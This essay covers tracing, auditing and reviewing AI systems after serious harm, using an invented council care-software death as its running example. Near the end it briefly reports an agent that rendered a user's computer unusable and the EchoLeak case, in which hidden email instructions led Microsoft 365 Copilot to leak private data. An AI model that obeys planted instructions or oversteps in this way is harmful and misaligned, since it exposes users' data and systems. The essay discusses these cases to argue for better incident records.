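# Tracing and Reviewing AI Systems After Serious Harm

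## What does it mean to trace and review an AI system?

AI systems, meaning software that learns its behaviour from examples, now help set people's benefits, diagnose their illnesses and steer their cars. Sometimes they contribute to serious harm. Tracing such a system means following records back from the harm to the data, software and people behind it. Reviewing it means examining that whole history and judging where it went wrong. Since at least 2017, professional societies and governments have asked for AI systems that can be traced and reviewed. Much of the argument since then has been about which records must be kept and who may read them.

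An invented case shows why tracing an AI system can be difficult. A city council uses AI software to recommend how many hours of home care each disabled resident should get. One spring the software recommends 14 hours a week for a woman with multiple sclerosis who had been getting 32, and a caseworker approves the figure. Three weeks later she falls while alone, lies on the kitchen floor overnight and dies in hospital. Her brother asks the council why it cut her hours. The council has a copy of its letter and the recommendation of 14 hours. The company that built the software has since replaced the model twice and kept neither old version. Nobody saved the information about her that the software used. The caseworker, who approves about sixty recommendations a day, does not remember this one.

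If the council had published a web page naming the software, describing its purpose and giving its average accuracy, that would have been transparency, which means making information about a system and its use available to those who have a reason to know it. Even an excellent page could contain nothing about his sister. Developers often publish model cards, short documents that describe a model and its limits. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared a set of them with a list of ethical requirements. The cards mostly covered basic facts, such as what a model can and cannot do, and none contained information on explaining the model's predictions.

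Traceability is the ability to follow a system's data, versions, decisions and actions back through records. With it, the council could start from the number 14 and work back to the model that ran that day, the file it read and the caseworker who clicked. Engineers had the idea long before AI. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites an international software standard that defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. It also cites a security principle from NIST, the US standards agency, that one should be able to trace an action to whoever it was taken for. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets a higher standard, which requires records of how a system worked and of how and why its makers built it. Even a complete trail would not resolve the brother's main grievance. It would show him which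 file and which version produced the figure, but someone would still have to judge whether 14 hours was defensible for a woman in her condition.

That requires a standard. A system is auditable if an outsider can test it or its history against a stated standard, such as the law on care entitlements. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) argues that a system can be auditable whether or not anyone can explain its workings. Its example is the newsroom ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The audit reported racial bias against defendants of colour. A similar audit of the council's software might show that it generally gives people with multiple sclerosis less than they are entitled to. But even if the audit found no such pattern, the woman's own figure could still be wrong.

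Much of what went wrong in her case may have had little to do with software. Somebody chose the product, somebody decided that one caseworker could check sixty recommendations a day, and perhaps nobody told the caseworkers that they could reject one. Reviewability, a term from *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), means that an organisation has recorded the whole decision process, including human decisions like these, well enough for someone to examine it afterwards.

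Finally, an explanation is an account of why the system produced this particular output, in terms a person can follow. It is what the brother asked for, and the easiest of these things to fake. Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) warn against confusing explanations with after-the-fact rationalisations that do not reflect the evidence or process behind a decision, in *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, written for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The council could type the woman's details into today's model, ask why 14 hours is enough, and probably get a fluent answer. But today's model did not make the recommendation, so the answer would be a rationalisation, however sensible it sounded.

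Sources vary a good deal in how they use terms such as traceability and reviewability. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) treats explainability and traceability as parts of transparency, and Verma and colleagues treat reviewability as part of auditability. The distinctions matter because an organisation can truthfully claim one of these properties while lacking the one an injured person needs.

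### The parts of a system

A decision that people attribute to "the AI" may involve several parts. Suppose the council's software runs on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which takes in and generates text. A reviewer might then have to examine each of the following.

| Part | What it is | In the care case |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | Past care assessments, perhaps from years of tight budgets |
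| Model weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output | Whatever the model learned about illness and hours of care |
| Model version | The particular model in use at a given moment | The spring version, which the company no longer has |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that accompany every request to the model | An instruction to recommend the fewest hours that are safe |
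| Retrieved documents | Files that the software looks up and passes to the model for one request | The woman's medical file, or an old copy of it |
| Tools | Other programs that the model can operate | The rota program that cancelled her evening visits |
| Human operators | The people who set up, instruct, supervise or overrule the system | The caseworker, and the manager who set the workload |

Any of these could be at fault while the rest worked as intended. They also change at different speeds. Training a new model takes a company considerable effort, but an employee can rewrite a system prompt in a minute, and the same model may then answer the same question differently. A record that names only the model is therefore not enough. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recommends a log, meaning a time-stamped record of what went into a system, what came out and what happened in between. For each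 decision, it recommends logging the input data, the algorithm version and any human intervention. For software like the council's, "input data" would have to include the system prompt and the retrieved documents, or the log would miss two of the more likely causes of the harm.

The parts usually belong to different organisations. The provider develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. Here the software company is the provider and the council is the deployer. The chain is often longer, because the company may have rented its language model from a larger firm and bought its training data from somebody else. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes how the parties in such a chain shift the blame. The provider points to how the customer used the product, the customer points to the complexity of the technology, and the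 member of staff at the end says they were only following the recommendation. Nobody can refute any of these claims without logs.

One response is to record the connections between the parts as well as the parts themselves. Singh, Cobbe and Norval call this "decision provenance", meaning the chain of inputs to a decision and its later effects, across technical and organisational boundaries. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which applies the idea to the recommendation system of a large social network, notes that earlier work argued for what should be traceable but did not map where the chain breaks in a real system of that kind. Baeza-Yates and Matthews address the same problem through responsibility. In their view, an organisation should answer for the entire system as deployed in its own setting, which would stop the council from sending the brother to the software company.

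### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is the difficulty of knowing how a system reaches its outputs. Jenna Burrell gave the standard account in 2016, distinguishing three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse.

The simplest source of opacity is deliberate secrecy, where a company hides its data, model or procedures to protect its business. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system belonged to an outside supplier and intellectual property rights protected it. Another source is lack of expertise. If the council gave the brother every line of code, he still would not understand it, though a specialist might. The last source is the model's complexity. A model that has learned from data works by arithmetic on a huge quantity of numbers, and that arithmetic need not correspond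 to any steps a human would recognise as reasoning, so even a specialist struggles to understand it.

The distinction is useful because the remedies are so different. A court order can end secrecy and money can hire expertise, but neither makes a complex model intelligible. That takes research, which may not succeed. Several of these sources can also affect the same system, so a reviewer who wins a long fight over secrecy may then find that nobody can interpret the model.

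A review may also find something quite ordinary. *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (Matthews, 2019) recounts a real dispute close to the invented one. People in Idaho asked why their benefits from Medicaid, public health cover for people on low incomes, had dropped, and were met with a claim of trade secrecy. Forced disclosure later revealed wrong input data, undisclosed problems in internal testing and basic statistical flaws in the formula. These problems had very little to do with complexity. Because Idaho's system was a formula, far simpler than a language model, the case is better evidence of what secrecy can hide than of how much disclosure would reveal today.

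Cobbe and colleagues add unwitting opacity to Burrell's three sources. It arises when the people who design and run a system do not think to record the parts of the process that a reviewer will later need. This is the council's main problem. It is also in one respect the worst kind of opacity, because a court can order a company to disclose only records that exist. Recording and releasing everything is the obvious remedy, but too much information, or information in the wrong form, can hide the relevant facts. Cobbe and colleagues note that some organisations hide them this way on purpose.

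Baeza-Yates and Matthews list five factors. Two, technical difficulty and competitive secrecy, match Burrell's. The other three are the cost of providing transparency, the privacy of the people in the data, and the use of personal data without the person's knowledge or consent. Privacy deserves more weight than it usually gets in this debate, because the file that would explain the woman's 14 hours is her medical record, and other residents' records may be in the training data.

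### Where the demand for review after harm comes from

Review after harm means examining a particular system and event because harm has occurred or someone credibly alleges that it has. Two sets of principles spread the idea in 2017. That same year, roboticists proposed an "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots.

One came from the ACM, whose US and European policy councils issued a joint statement that May. Its sixth principle, as reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), is that organisations should record models, algorithms, data and decisions so that they can be audited "in cases where harm is suspected". Matthews explains that the ACM wanted people to be able to inspect systems and compare them with whatever ethical standards applied, rather than to prescribe an ethics for AI. According to the statement, public scrutiny of training data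 gives the best chance of correcting errors, but privacy, trade secrets and the risk that people will game the system can justify limiting access to "qualified and authorized individuals". Another principle holds institutions responsible for decisions made with algorithms even when they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms work.

The other set, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), came out of a conference at Asilomar in California. Principle 7, "Failure Transparency", is a single sentence: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." It doesn't specify who should be able to do this. Only principle 8, which covers courts, is more specific, requiring an explanation that a "competent human authority" can audit. The trigger also differs from the ACM's. Read strictly, principle 7 applies once an AI system has caused harm, and causation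 is often disputed. The council could reply that the woman died of a fall. Under the ACM's wording, the brother's suspicion would be enough to start a review.

Hibbard (2017) objected to the whole approach within weeks, in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*. He thought transparency about harm and judicial decisions was "much too narrow", because much of what advanced AI does will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. This is a good point, since a review that starts only after a complaint will miss every harm that nobody notices, and the residents whose hours fell from 20 to 17 may never have complained. That is a reason to want other kinds of oversight too, but it hardly counts against investigating the deaths that people do notice.

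Official bodies followed two years later and mostly dropped the requirement that harm occur first. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel, published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). In the passage that Verma and colleagues quote, auditability means that someone can assess algorithms, data and design processes, "especially in critical applications". This definition emphasizes important uses, whether or not they have caused harm. The group also called for adequate and accessible redress.

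In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. It calls for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions to allow analysis of a system's outputs and "responses to inquiry". The Recommendation is not legally binding, and it does not specify who might inquire or when. The original text placed this provision under robustness, security and safety, next to advice on managing technical risk. The May 2024 revision moved it to accountability, which makes traceability less a feature of good engineering and more something that organisations owe to people with questions.

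UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI goes further than the other texts, which ask organisations to be ready for an investigation. It asks member states to ensure that harms caused through AI systems are investigated and redressed, and to promote auditability and traceability for that purpose. Where there is a serious threat to human rights, transparency may extend to sharing code or datasets.

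The ACM tightened its wording in October 2022, in the statement by Baeza-Yates and Matthews. Harm may now be "suspected or alleged", so an outside accusation is enough. The records must allow others to replicate the results as well as audit them. The council's supplier failed this test when it discarded the spring version. Organisations should publish their auditing strategies so that individuals, public interest groups and researchers can suggest improvements. They may still cite trade secrets and privacy to restrict access to qualified people, but they may no longer do so to limit third-party scrutiny or to avoid acknowledging and repairing errors. The statement leaves legal liability to lawmakers and does not specify who decides which outsiders are qualified.

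## Why review a system after serious harm, and what must be shown first?

A government could try to check every AI system before release and keep checking it afterwards, or it could wait until a system appears to have seriously hurt someone and then examine that system closely. The case for waiting usually relies on some of these premises.

1. After harm, a reviewer has a concrete question to answer.
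2. The review intrudes only on systems with a record of harm.
3. An organisation owes an answer to the people its system has harmed.
4. Other organisations can learn from the failure.
5. Companies that expect a review will be more careful.

If all five claims hold, outsiders should be able to review a system once it has done serious harm. Each claim is partly true, but several are weaker than they look.

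### Testing the premises

A reviewer who starts from the woman's death can ask whether the council's care software would have recommended more than 14 hours if it had read a current medical file. In a general inspection, the reviewer would first have to decide what to look for. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) treats whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision as one of the main questions an explanation should answer. To support narrow audits, the Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, quotes a study that found the best audits focus on "particular types of mis-prediction" rather than the average prediction. But a company can look for types of error before anyone gets hurt, so this finding supports focused review more than it supports waiting for harm. A specific question can also be too narrow. The brother asks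 about the 14 hours, but the explanation may be somebody's decision to give each caseworker sixty recommendations a day.

The premise about limited intrusion has had political support. ITIF (2018), a US technology think tank, proposed a "harms-based approach", in which regulators would punish intentional harm and impose little or no penalty for unintentional, harmless actions. It was concerned that overregulation would limit innovation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that explanations take time and effort that people could spend on something more useful. This is fair, but nobody knows in advance which system will hurt someone, so every organisation whose system could do serious harm has to keep records, including the many that will never face a review. Waiting for harm therefore reduces the number of systems outsiders examine much more than it reduces the work of preparing for review.

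The duty to answer victims is the hardest premise to dispute, because it holds even if a review saves no money and prevents nothing. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefits. It disproportionately flagged citizens with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. Officials told people who challenged the system that they could not access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

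Doshi-Velez and colleagues give three conditions for when someone owes an explanation. The decision must have affected somebody other than the person who made it, there must be some value in knowing whether it was mistaken, and some reason to suspect that it was. The brother can meet all three, since the council more than halved his seriously ill sister's care and could still correct other residents' hours. But they also hold that if there is no recourse for a harm, nothing justifies the resources needed to explain it. That seems too strict, because he could reasonably want to know why his sister died even if no court would award him compensation and the council had already scrapped the software.

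Others can learn from a failure only if someone shares what went wrong. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, examined lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found that when court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws, the cases often settled. A settlement may compensate a victim, but if its terms are confidential, the next council to buy the software learns nothing from it. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a more reliable way to spread the lessons. A government agency would investigate the cause of an incident and could then require all relevant AI providers to improve their safety procedures, much as US regulators do in aviation and nuclear power.

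Economists have studied deterrence in the most detail, though for accidents in general. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, consider a firm that must choose a level of care, x, without knowing exactly how much care a court will later demand. The firm tries to minimise

C(x) + A(x) × R(x)

where C(x) is the cost of taking care, A(x) is the expected cost of accidents and R(x) is the probability that a court will find the firm's care inadequate. Society would rather it minimised C(x) + A(x), the full cost. Because R(x) is below 1, the firm ignores some of the harm, which pulls it towards too little care. But extra care also lowers R(x), which pulls it the other way and can even lead it to spend too much.

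Whether a firm takes too much or too little care depends on how vague the legal standard is. If the firm knows almost exactly how much care the law requires, a little more care makes liability much less likely, so the firm will tend to take too much. When the standard is very uncertain, a little more care hardly changes the chance of liability, and the firm will tend to take too little. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty about the standard. The standard for AI is probably also very uncertain today.

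Deterrence also has a simpler problem. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell points out that firms may never be sued for the harm they do, or may be unable to pay for it. If only one bereaved family in ten ever asks questions, a company that cares only about money will take into account only about a tenth of the harm. The prospect of review is therefore a weak deterrent where victims rarely notice what happened to them.

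### The case for checking earlier

The most obvious objection to waiting for harm before acting is that no review can help the woman in the invented case, who is already dead. Economic theory supports this objection. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that relying on negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation can only be partial, as with death or serious injury. The ACM's 2022 principles give attention to audits after harm, but they also call for developers to carry out extensive impact assessments before deployment. Baeza-Yates and Matthews also want independent verification for systems with a critical impact on life and well-being.

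Irion (2021) reports in *How can accountability of AI and a high level of consumer protection* that Germany's Data Ethics Commission went further and recommended using a live interface for "always-on" oversight of algorithmic systems with a high potential for harm. With such an interface, a regulator might have noticed in the spring that recommendations for people with multiple sclerosis had dropped sharply, perhaps in time to restore the woman's evening visits.

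Continuous checking also answers Hibbard's objection about harms that nobody perceives. OnLabor's *Litigation Can Help Curb Algorithmic Discrimination in Hiring. Here's How* gives an example. If an automated system decides who sees a job advertisement, the people it leaves out have had no contact with the employer, so they have no basis for a complaint. Someone has to look for this kind of harm. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) lists audits that researchers and civil society have carried out on systems already in use, including one of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system, which was biased against immigrants.

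Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, argue that auditing only "after the fact" leads to reactive, punitive measures. They want auditing throughout a system's life, partly so that developers come to see it as help with their work. Developers who expect punishment might also write less down, which would damage the records that a later review needs. They have a clear incentive to do this, though it is unclear how often it happens.

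The usual reply is that checks before release and review after harm complement each other. The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* made this reply to the harms-based proposal. It praised the proposal's account of how to discipline companies once a regulator has established an injury, and added that regulators and industry should also think about good practice in advance. Verma and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires both assessments before high-risk systems reach the market and monitoring afterwards. Neither can easily replace the other. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), even sophisticated checks before release cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only through real-world use.

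Shavell's work explains why a mixture of liability and regulation tends to do better than either alone. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine which is preferable: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and administrative costs. For AI, these factors conflict. The provider usually knows far more about its system than a regulator does, which favours letting it choose its own precautions and holding it liable for the results. But the provider also has a good chance of escaping a lawsuit, which favours setting rules in advance.

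The reply is right in general, but it fails in at least two situations. One is when the early check is worthless. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes audits that give false assurance and may even excuse the harms they were meant to reduce. It recounts how Google submitted an outside privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period. A company with such a certificate may be better able to resist a later review than one with none.

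It also fails where the law provides for review after harm but it doesn't happen in practice. Kolstad and colleagues show that when firms face both safety rules and liability, the rules should demand less care than they would alone, because the threat of liability also makes firms take care. This result supports lighter checks before release only where there is a real chance that a court will hold the firm liable. If victims cannot get the evidence, that chance is close to zero, and by the same model the rules should demand as much care as they would without liability.

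### What should start a review?

Different triggers ask for different amounts of evidence. Laws set their own thresholds for a "serious incident", but the underlying options are fairly simple.

| Trigger | What it would take in the care case | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected harm | The brother believes that the cut in hours killed his sister | Groundless reviews, including some that rivals or cranks start |
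| Plausible harm | The council more than halved her care and cancelled her evening visits, and she then lay on the floor overnight | Missing harms that leave victims with no facts to point to |
| Demonstrated harm | Proof that the software caused her death | Hardly any reviews, however much harm there is |
| Near miss | A caseworker notices a recommendation of 14 hours and rejects it | A flood of trivial reports, or staff who stop reporting |

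The ACM chose suspected harm, and later alleged harm, as its trigger. This is sensible for keeping records, because a false alarm does little damage. False alarms would do much more damage if every allegation entitled an outsider to read a company's code and its customers' medical files. A competitor could then invent a grievance to gain access.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that the threshold for demanding an explanation should vary with the case. Society may require less evidence of a bad decision when the injury is serious and someone could plainly put it right, and it may demand an explanation for even a fairly minor harm when there is strong reason to suspect a bad decision. This is close to how people already treat human decisions. It also explains why some events, such as a self-driving car swerving off an empty road, need almost no further evidence. The weakness is that somebody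 has to judge how serious the harm is and how strong the suspicion is, and the company and the family will rarely agree on either.

A near miss can trigger a review before anyone is hurt, which partly answers the objection about irreversible harm. Ortega defines this trigger most precisely, for advanced AI systems that might threaten national security. Before release, the provider would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough. One claim might be that the system cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. An incident is "any event which weakens a claim" in that document, and the provider would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. If an amateur used the system to find an exploitable flaw, the provider would have to report this even if no attack followed.

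This is neat because it ties the trigger to something the company has already put in writing. But it also gives the company an incentive to write little, since a vague claim is hard to weaken, so the agency would have to reject vague cases before release. Ortega designed the scheme for extreme threats. It would need a lot of adjustment for a council's care software, where a caseworker might disagree with several recommendations every day.

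Demonstrated harm sounds like the fairest trigger, since it protects companies from mere accusation. In practice it is close to useless for a single victim, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that 2% of residents who receive home care go into hospital after a fall each year, and that the software raises this to 3%. To demonstrate the increase, someone would have to compare residents whose hours the software helped to set with similar residents whose hours it did not. The number needed in each group is approximately

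n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.02 and 0.03. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the software in fact makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an increase of this size if it is real. The first part of the formula comes to 7.84, the square bracket to 0.0487, and the squared difference to 0.0001. So n is 7.84 × 487, or about 3,800 residents in each group.

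A study of that size would be expected to find roughly 115 hospital admissions with the software and 76 without it, while the brother knows of one case. Rarer outcomes require far larger studies. If the rates were a hundred times lower, rising from 0.02% to 0.03%, each group would need about 392,000 people. Only a very dangerous tool could be detected quickly, since an increase from 2% to 10% would take about 135 people in each group.

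Even a perfect study would not settle an individual case. Of the 115 admissions with the software, about 76 would have happened anyway. If the software never prevents a fall, the chance that it caused any particular one of the 115 is about one in three, below the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually require. The brother might learn more from a single log entry showing that the software read an out-of-date medical file than from thousands of other people's outcomes. But the council and its supplier hold both the log and the data on those outcomes.

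### Proof that only the other side holds

This makes a high threshold circular, because the brother needs the records to show that the software did harm but must show this before he can see them. Cen and colleagues call this a "Catch-22". They use "privatization of proof" for a situation in which a private party controls the evidence and can demand a justification for access that nobody could give without already having access. By their count, courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 disputes over the source code of one DNA-analysis program.

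Software could make some kinds of wrongdoing easier to prove. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), an essay on US discrimination law, argues that disparities between groups are easier to detect when an algorithm makes the decisions. It contends that lawsuits over these disparities fail because plaintiffs lack information ("plaintiffs cannot challenge what they cannot see"), not because the law is inadequate.

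One way out is to require much less evidence for preserving a record than for letting someone read it, because preservation intrudes much less. Criminal law already works this way for electronic data. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on its cybercrime convention says the convention created a power to order rapid preservation because people can alter or delete data in seconds. It adds that the safeguards that apply to interception "need not apply equally to preservation". A draft of the UN's cybercrime convention, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, would have custodians preserve data for up to 90 days, renewable, while the authorities seek disclosure. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), which has applied since August 2026, authorities in one member state can send preservation orders directly to service providers in another. According to the summary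 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these orders are available for any criminal offence if a similar domestic case would allow one.

These powers belong to criminal investigators, and the brother would need a civil equivalent. It would require the council and the company to preserve the model version, the woman's inputs and the logs, without showing them to anyone, on little more than a death and a reasonable suspicion. Preserving records raises privacy concerns. OpenAI objected that a US court order to keep chat logs that users had deleted infringed those users' privacy. But the records can be deleted later, and they usually cannot be recovered if they are deleted too early.

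Opening the records should require more evidence, but only evidence that an outsider could plausibly have. US courts normally expect a claimant to state a plausible case before discovery, the stage at which a court can make the other side hand over evidence. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2010) suggests that judges allow "plausibility discovery", a limited early look at the facts so that claimants can show their claims are plausible. For the brother, this might mean seeing the log of one recommendation, but not yet the source code.

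Cen and colleagues propose a more elaborate test for judges. The judge first asks whether the claimant is unable to prove the claim with what they have, and whether they could prove it with the other side's access. If so, the judge works out the minimum access that would reproduce the elements of the claim. In a hiring case, this might be the ability to run applications through the system, information on how the employer uses it, and possibly a sample of real applications. The claimant can ask for something different, as long as

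benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access

Benefit here means benefit to the claimant, and risk means risk to the company. The company may offer a substitute that would serve the claimant equally well. If secrecy matters most to the company, it may instead accept an adverse inference, meaning the court can draw unfavourable conclusions from the missing evidence.

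A great merit of the test is that claiming a trade secret does not end the discussion. Some circularity remains, because the judge must estimate at the start what the records would prove, even though the claimant has never seen them. The two sides are also unlikely to agree on numbers for the benefits and risks. Still, a judge who must roughly estimate both is likely to do better than one who simply asks the claimant for proof.

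A bolder approach moves the burden of proof to the company. According to OnLabor, Ifeoma Ajunwa argues that if an employer fails to audit its hiring software, a court should presume that it intended to discriminate unless it can show otherwise. Her reasoning is that employers have a duty not to discriminate and know more than applicants do about the risk of biased software. A rejected applicant would then need to prove only that there was no audit, which is much easier than proving bias. Employers might respond by buying the cheapest audit available, and the German Marshall Fund's examples suggest that some audits would be very cheap.

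All of this assumes there is something to preserve or open. The Council of Europe's preservation measures cover only data that somebody has already collected and stored. Their drafters discussed requiring service providers to routinely keep data about communications traffic, but could not agree. A preservation order issued the morning after the woman's death would not have recovered information that nobody had saved. A court could count the missing information against the council, but it would have less reason to do so if no rule had required the council to keep it.

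## What records must exist before anything goes wrong?

An organisation has to decide what to record before it knows who will complain or about what. If it waits for a complaint, it may find, as the council did, that nobody kept the useful records. Cobbe and colleagues, who introduced reviewability, offer a systematic way to decide, based on how English courts review the decisions of human officials.

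### Recording the whole decision

When someone challenges a public body through judicial review, the court generally asks whether the official reached the decision properly, not whether it was right. Officials may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. They must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, rely on accurate facts, and avoid appearing biased. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons. Judges have reviewed life-and-death decisions this way for decades, although they cannot observe an official's thinking.

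Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can treat automated decisions similarly. To find out whether the council considered the right information, a reviewer would look at the factors the developers chose, the training data, what the software read about the woman and what it showed the caseworker. To find out whether the caseworker really made the decision, the reviewer might check how often caseworkers rejected a recommendation. Neither check requires anyone to explain the model's calculations.

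They also hold that explaining the model is not enough, because many problems start elsewhere, in the system's purpose, the assumptions behind its design or the way people use it. Suppose a perfect explanation of the 14 hours showed that the model gave great weight to an assessment saying the woman could walk unaided. That would not show that the assessment was four years old, or that managers had known for months that the software was reading old files. This is a strong argument against relying on explanations alone. But a review of the process can miss faults in the model itself. The figure can be indefensible even when every step was in order, and committee minutes will not show a fault in the model's weights.

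The records start with commissioning, when an organisation decides it wants a system. Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping documents on the system's aim, scope and justification, including board minutes and consultants' reports. They also recommend keeping any impact assessment, along with a record of who carried it out and what changed as a result. Procurement records include tenders, contracts, checks on the supplier and the tests the product had to pass. Technical accounts usually leave this stage out, though it may matter most in the council's case. Minutes could show whether councillors bought the software to assess need more fairly or to save money. A good contract would have required the company to keep old versions and answer questions about them.

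When building a model, developers should record where their data came from, how they filled in missing values and which proxies they used for things they could not measure directly. If they trained the council's software on the hours that past assessors had awarded, they treated awards as a proxy for need, and a reviewer would want to know who approved that. Training records should include the methods the developers tried and discarded, and enough of the settings for a reviewer to partly reconstruct the model.

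Testing records should state what counted as success. In the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, critics found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black defendants medium or high risk at more than double the rate for white defendants. The developers replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. A program generally cannot meet both definitions of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates, so the records should state which definition was chosen.

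Once the system is in use, the organisation should log inputs, outputs, versions and times, and how the software presents its results to staff. It should also record what followed each decision, such as the council's letter and the cancelled evening visits. Cobbe and colleagues insist on records of what actually happens, because practice often differs from the manual. The council's manual may say that caseworkers read every medical file, but with sixty recommendations a day they probably don't.

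An organisation should also keep records of investigations, including why each audit took place, what it found and what was fixed. It should record what it disclosed, to whom and on what legal basis. Because these files are sensitive, it should log who opens them.

Under the framework, records should be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who may demand an account. Each organisation has to work out what to write down to meet that standard. This flexibility is reasonable in a framework meant to cover both credit and immigration, but it leaves the choice to people who may not realise what a reviewer will need, a problem Cobbe and colleagues call unwitting opacity. More specific lists of what to record for particular technologies would help.

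### What language models add

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, list records to keep in advance. A language model's behaviour can change without retraining, so they propose giving version numbers to its prompts, searchable documents, tools and safety filters, and logging every change to them. In their example, an imaginary bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. They write that in many organisations, the facts needed to investigate this would be scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.

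They propose a single chronological trail of events in a common format. Each event has an identifier, a time, the system and the person or program involved, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A "details" field holds the rest. Suppose on 3 March an employee of the council's supplier changed the system prompt to ask for the fewest hours that are safe. The trail would show the time, the employee, the affected deployment and the prompt version. A reviewer could then check whether the recommended hours dropped on 4 March.

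Human decisions go into the same trail. An approval event records who allowed a model into use, for what purpose and why. A risk waiver records permission to depart from a normal safeguard under stated conditions, and an attestation records a formal statement, for example that a licence covers the training data. An industry could agree that every deployment event must follow an approval event, so that a simple program could spot unauthorised releases.

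The architecture has three layers, called capture, store and use. Small programs attached to the training, deployment and customer-facing software capture events as they happen. The store accepts new entries but should not allow anyone to alter old ones. Auditors use the store to check its integrity, reconstruct a timeline or export some of the entries. Where several companies are involved, each can publish signed references to its own entries without sharing the contents. The council's trail could then refer to the supplier's entries, although these references are only useful while the supplier keeps the entries.

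Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version, which shows that developers can add such a trail to common tools with little code. It has yet to be tested in real investigations. For each request to the model, the prototype logs fingerprints of the request and response, with an optional short preview. A fingerprint can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but it cannot be used to recover a lost one. With this log alone, the brother might learn that the software read something about his sister at 9.14, but not what it read. Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

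### What agents add

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. One request may lead to hundreds of actions, some of them in other organisations' systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed the system until it became unusable. A reviewer investigating such a case would need to know what the agent did, what it saw and what state the computer was in at each step. The paper recommends that developers and deployers keep three kinds of information.

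| Kind of information | What to retain | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System and user prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and the inputs and outputs of surrounding software, all with times and identifiers | Whether the agent misread its instructions, followed hidden ones or never received a crucial fact |
| System documentation and change logs | Architecture, training methods and data, test results, safeguards, exact versions and settings, and what changed in each update | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
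| Tool information | Each tool's version and instructions, how the agent gained access, what it attempted, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use | Whether the tool failed, or gave the agent more power than the task needed |

The EchoLeak security flaw shows why these records matter. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public accounts left out the details that would explain why the attack worked. Ezell and colleagues could say only that the assistant may have mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or may have recognised them and complied anyway. The assistant's prompts and written reasoning might have shown which of these happened, and the right fix could depend on that.

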